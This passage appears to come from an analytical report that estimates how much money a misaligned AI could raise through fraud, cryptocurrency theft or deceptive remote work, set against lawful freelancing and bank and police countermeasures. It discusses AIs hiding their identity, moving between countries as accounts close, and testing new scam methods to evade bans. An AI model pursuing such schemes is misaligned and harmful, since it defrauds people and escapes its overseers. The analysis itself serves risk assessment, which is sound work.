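The few copies might well lose money. If an account costs $85 and lasts 20 conversations, and one person in 50 pays, the AI spends about $213 to win each payment, which is more than the $100 in the low column. At a dollar an hour, the middle estimate of $12,800 would pay for a single copy for only about a year and a half. The $16 million would pay for about 1,800 copies for a year, if the AI could spend all of it on compute.

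### Which inputs matter most

The following table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and holds the others at their middle values.

| Input that changes | A few copies | Thousands of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Paying victims (n) | $1,300 to $128,000 | $4.8 million to $159 million |
| Average loss (v) | $5,100 to $56,000 | $3.2 million to $25 million |
| Part that reaches the AI (k) | $12,200 to $15,400 | $15 million to $19 million |
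| Costs (c) | $3,200 to $21,000 | $13 million to $20 million |
| Income from AI agents (V) | $12,800 to $21,000 | $16 million to $20 million |
| Retained share (q) | $8,000 to $15,200 | $10 million to $19 million |

The number of victims matters most in both cases and has the weakest evidence of any input. Costs matter far more in the case with few copies, because they could take nearly everything those copies earn. Most of the effort that goes into choosing a savings rate or a laundering fee would be better spent on estimating how many payments an AI could collect.

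The inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high at once. If their errors are independent, we can combine them by squaring each input's effect on the logarithm of A, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the thousands of copies, this narrows the range from $0.4 million–$440 million to about $2 million–$170 million. The true range is probably wider, because the errors aren't independent. An AI that keeps losing accounts would collect fewer payments, have more of its money frozen and pay more for replacements.

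### Why 1% is probably too much

For a few copies, even the high estimate is less than a hundredth of the $177 million that the shortcut gives. For thousands of copies, the middle estimate is $16 million, about an eleventh of the shortcut's figure. Frozen payments, costs and spending explain only part of this second gap, reducing $177 million to $68 million with the middle inputs. The rest of the drop happens because 7,000 victims losing $5,900 each come to 0.23% of the FBI's fraud figure, not 1%.

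To keep $177 million with the other inputs at their middle values, the AI would need about 78,000 victims a year, more than eleven times as many as the larger call-centre group had. At $1,087 per victim, it would need about 423,000. Those numbers aren't impossible, but anyone who assumes a 1% share ought to explain how the AI would find that many victims.

Newcomers' low earnings are the best reason to doubt that a small operation would make much money. The median affiliate in one of the leaked medicine programmes earned $292 a year, even with the programme processing payments. A few copies of an AI working without partners would lack that service.

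Rival scammers hardly affect an AI running a few copies, since its 200 victims are a negligible share of the 15 million Americans who, by Gallup's estimate, lose money to scams each year. They matter much more to an AI targeting 70,000 victims, because human fraud rings can use the same models to look for the same people, and they already have accounts and partners.

The objection that partners would demand a larger share is weaker than it seems, because raising their share, c, from 0.40 to 0.52 lowers the large operation's income by only a fifth. Some partners also accept very little. The Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) describes a man who received about S$300 for sharing access to a bank account, which criminals then used to launder more than S$160,000. His fee was about 0.2% of that money. He was also sentenced to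 six months in prison, so he probably didn't understand the risk, and a large operation couldn't count on always finding such people. The few copies have a different problem, which is that they have no partners.

### What could make it too low

The most common reason to think an estimate based on the FBI's figure is too low is that many losses go unreported. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. If the AI's share stays at 1%, using a survey total of $65 billion instead of the FBI's figure makes its estimated income 3.7 times as large. But unreported losses matter only if the AI would otherwise run out of victims. It doesn't come close to running out in either estimate, since even 70,000 victims are less than 0.5% of Gallup's 15 million.

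The low cost of an AI's labour is a better argument, but it applies mainly to large operations. An AI can talk to a million people a month, which is more than a ring with 480 workers can manage. If it also had enough accounts to receive the money, it could earn more than the high estimate. If it has only a few copies and a few accounts, cheap conversations only help it choose better victims.

An AI could also take sums too small to interest a human worker, but small scams bring in less money than their number suggests. Assuming the FTC's reporting rate of 2%, losses under $1,000 came to about $7.7 billion in 2024. If AIs doubled these losses and changed nothing else, total fraud losses would rise by 4% on the FTC's high estimate of the total, or 25% on its low one.

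Languages probably matter more. A call centre needs Danish speakers to defraud Danes, but the same AI can work in dozens of languages. The United States accounts for only about 15% of the losses in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 42 markets. Working in many languages also helps small operations, because a few copies can pick a country where platforms close accounts slowly and move to another when closures speed up. The copies still need a way to receive money from each country.

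AI agents add very little as victims in late 2026, when people still approve most payments, but that could change within a few years. In the earlier example, where agents pay for a tenth of online shopping and one fraudster takes 1% of that spending, V reaches $196 million before costs, twelve times the middle estimate for thousands of copies. Only an operation with many fake shops and many accounts could collect that much.

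The fraud figure is therefore much too high for a few copies. It is probably also too high for thousands of copies, but an AI that solved the problem of receiving money could earn more than that.

### Illegal income that isn't fraud

A fraud figure leaves out other crimes. The FBI recorded $3.2 billion in 2025 losses from internet crime that it doesn't count as fraud, including $1.3 billion from breaches of personal data. Its figure for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is $32 million. The FBI warns that this is artificially low, because some organisations don't report how much they lost and the figure normally leaves out lost business and repair costs.

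North Korea's IT workers show how blurred the line between fraud and ordinary work can be. According to the FBI, North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote jobs at foreign companies by deception. They send their earnings home, and some have stolen data. A misaligned AI could similarly hide what it is and do the work. The employer would get the work it paid for, so fraud totals would miss much of this income.

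The largest sums come from breaking into companies that hold cryptocurrency. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, dates the attack to about 29 October and reports that the FBI blames North Korea. People did this, not an AI acting on its own, but the amount stolen equals 36% of a year's fraud losses in the FBI's figures and about 390 times the middle estimate for thousands of copies.

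The thieves won't keep all of it. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, or 43% of it, by 12 November. Frozen money isn't necessarily returned, and such a quick response is unusual. Global Ledger's *$187.75B in high-risk exposure across 99 crypto exchanges* finds that victims of cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026 got back 10.9% of the value stolen, up from 4.6% a year earlier.

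How much North Korea will keep is harder to work out. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes a researcher who says that this hacking group quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The freezes hurt only the launderers if they paid up front, but the hackers lose too if they are owed a percentage of whatever gets through. The laundering was largely automated, with about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets. The co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought this was ordinary automation overseen by people, not the work of an AI agent.

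The Binance theft is a poor basis for estimating yearly income. Greig reports that suspected North Korean hacks have taken more than $13 billion since 2021. If that total includes Binance, that one theft accounts for almost half of it. Suppose an AI had a 1% chance each year of a theft that left it with $1 billion. Its expected income from theft would be $10 million a year, not far below the $16 million from fraud, but it would get nothing in 99 years out of 100. Adding $10 million to an estimate of fraud income would hide this. It is better to show a large theft as a separate scenario, because an AI with $1 billion would be a very different problem from one that earned $10 million every year.

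Deception and hacking can also overlap. AP describes another scheme, which the FBI attributes to North Korea, that used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos to steal $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. That is about $267 million a year, which is within the range for thousands of copies. A state with years of practice and established launderers ran the scheme, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what a newcomer should expect.

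### Lawful work may pay better

An AI that doesn't care about the law may still prefer to obey it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had a success rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, meaning that reviewers judged about two in five of its freelance projects at least as good as a professional's. If clients pay $200 per project, and only for acceptable work, each attempt brings in an average of $83 before costs. An AI could then earn the few copies' $12,800 with about 155 attempts a year, or three a week, but it would need about 195,000 a year, or 534 a day, to earn $16 million.

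So fraud looks like a poor choice for a small AI, if it can get freelance work. The index gives the AI its projects, whereas a real freelancer has to find clients and pass a platform's identity checks. An AI that does this under a false identity isn't working entirely lawfully, though its clients have much less reason to complain than a fraud victim does. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions, and noted that no comprehensive test measured revenue and running costs together. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% makes the first finding look dated, but a success rate doesn't measure profit.

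An AI's risk of losing its business can matter more than its monthly income. If an AI earns m a month and has a chance p each month of losing its business, it can expect to earn a total of m/p before that happens. Suppose fraud pays $30,000 a month with a 20% monthly risk, and honest work pays $10,000 a month with a 1% risk. The expected total is $150,000 from fraud and $1 million from honest work. An AI might still choose fraud if it needs a large sum within weeks, or if it expects its developer to shut it down soon whatever it does.

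Lawful work also has limits at large scale, because thousands of copies bidding for the same projects would push prices down, and other people's agents will be bidding too. But the market for lawful work is far larger than the market for fraud, so an AI that could do most remote jobs well would probably have more room to increase its earnings there.

### How quickly defences respond

Singapore's scam losses rose 70.6% in 2024, to at least S$1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force. But losses from "fake friend" calls, in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim knows, fell significantly that year. The police credit measures by the government, banks and telephone companies. Overall, scam cases then fell 27.6% in 2025 and losses fell 17.9%, according to the police's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. In the first half of 2026, cases were down another 14.4% from a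 year earlier, and losses another 17.9%.

The fall in cases is better evidence than the fall in losses. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the losses in 2024. Without them, that year's total would have been about S$875 million, less than the S$913 million lost in 2025. Losses also seem to have stopped falling. They were S$413 million in the second half of 2025 (the annual figure minus the first-half figure) and S$411 million in the first half of 2026.

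Results vary a lot between types of scam. This table compares the Singapore Police Force's figures for the first half of 2026 with those for the first half of 2025.

| Type | Losses, first half of 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | S$169.8 million | −5.1% |
| Impersonation of government officials | S$90.8 million | −31.7% |
| Business email compromise | S$57.3 million | +193.1% |
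| Online shopping scams | S$8.3 million | +18.9% |
| Payments in cryptocurrency (overlaps with the other rows) | S$65.5 million | −43.0% |

Losses to scammers who impersonated officials fell by S$42 million from a year earlier, but losses to business email compromise rose by S$38 million. We don't know whether the same criminals switched, and with only 262 cases of business email compromise, a few large ones could explain much of the increase. But other scams have also come back after declining. Business email compromise losses fell significantly in 2025 before rising in 2026, and so did the number of online shopping cases. Impersonation on social media fell in 2024, but cases were up 47.9% in the first half of 2026. Fake friend calls, however, have kept falling.

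Singapore is also a small country where the police work closely with banks and can order Apple, Google and Meta to act. The FBI's figures look much worse. Investment fraud losses rose 89% between 2023 and 2025, and losses to government impersonators nearly doubled in 2025 alone. The one large drop was in losses to non-payment and non-delivery scams, which fell 36% in 2025. Complaints about these scams increased, so the drop may be due to fewer very large cases.

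The FBI and its banking partners are freezing more stolen money, but the number of cases is growing faster than the amount frozen. In 2024 they froze $469 million in 2,651 domestic cases, according to the FTC. The FBI's domestic figures for 2025 are $507 million and 3,574 cases, or 8% more money from 35% more cases. The average amount frozen per case fell, but the mix of cases changed, so the drop doesn't prove that the FBI and banks got slower.

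A determined country can therefore cut a type of fraud noticeably within about a year, though some types recover. Banks and platforms can stop a particular trick much faster, since they can block an account or website as soon as they recognise it.

### Early income can mislead

A new method of fraud may earn a lot before anyone recognises it. Suppose an AI makes $2 million in its first month with a new method, and that income then halves each month as banks and platforms respond. The method brings in $4 million in total. Multiplying the first month's income by twelve gives $24 million, six times the actual total.

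The AI can replace a method that stops working. Qu and colleagues expect profit opportunities to decay, and describe an agent that monitors its bans and profits, tests changes to its methods and keeps only the ones that work. If the AI in the example found one equally good method every month, its income would level off at $4 million a month. If it found one every six months, it would average about $670,000 a month. Its income over several years therefore depends on how often it can find methods that defenders haven't seen, which no one has measured. Habits that all the copies share would make such methods harder to find, since the habits could carry over from one method to the next.

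A small AI may instead earn least in its first months, because it starts without accounts, partners or a record of paying its debts. If it survives them, it might earn more later, even if each method earns less over time. An estimate should therefore specify the period it covers and whether the operation is new or established.

### Common mistakes

Most bad estimates of an AI's fraud income contain at least one of these errors. The examples start from the shortcut's $177 million.

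| Mistake | How to recognise it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a share to gross losses | Nothing comes off for frozen payments, costs or spending | Makes the result 2.6 times too high with the middle inputs |
| Counting cheap labour twice | The estimate starts from victims' losses, then adds a bonus because an AI pays no wages | A 19% bonus gives $211 million, more than the victims lost |
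| Treating the market as fixed | Income rises in step with the number of copies | A hundred times as many copies would take all $17.7 billion |
| Adding AI victims who are already in the total | V includes losses that users reported as ordinary fraud | Counts the same money in both L and V |
| Correcting twice for unreported losses | A survey total appears next to a u above 1 | Turns $65 billion of American losses into $240 billion if u is 3.7 |
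| Treating a good month or a famous theft as normal | The estimate multiplies a short period by twelve, or uses Binance as a yearly figure | Can make the result many times too high |

Cheap labour can properly be counted in both c and n. It lowers c because the AI pays no wages, and it can raise n because the AI can talk to more people.

Dividing the estimated income by the average loss gives the number of victims, which reveals several of these errors. If an AI takes $1 billion a year at $1,087 per victim, it needs about 920,000 victims a year, or 2,500 a day. Anyone who makes this estimate should be able to explain where those people come from, which accounts receive their money, and why the banks holding those accounts don't notice.
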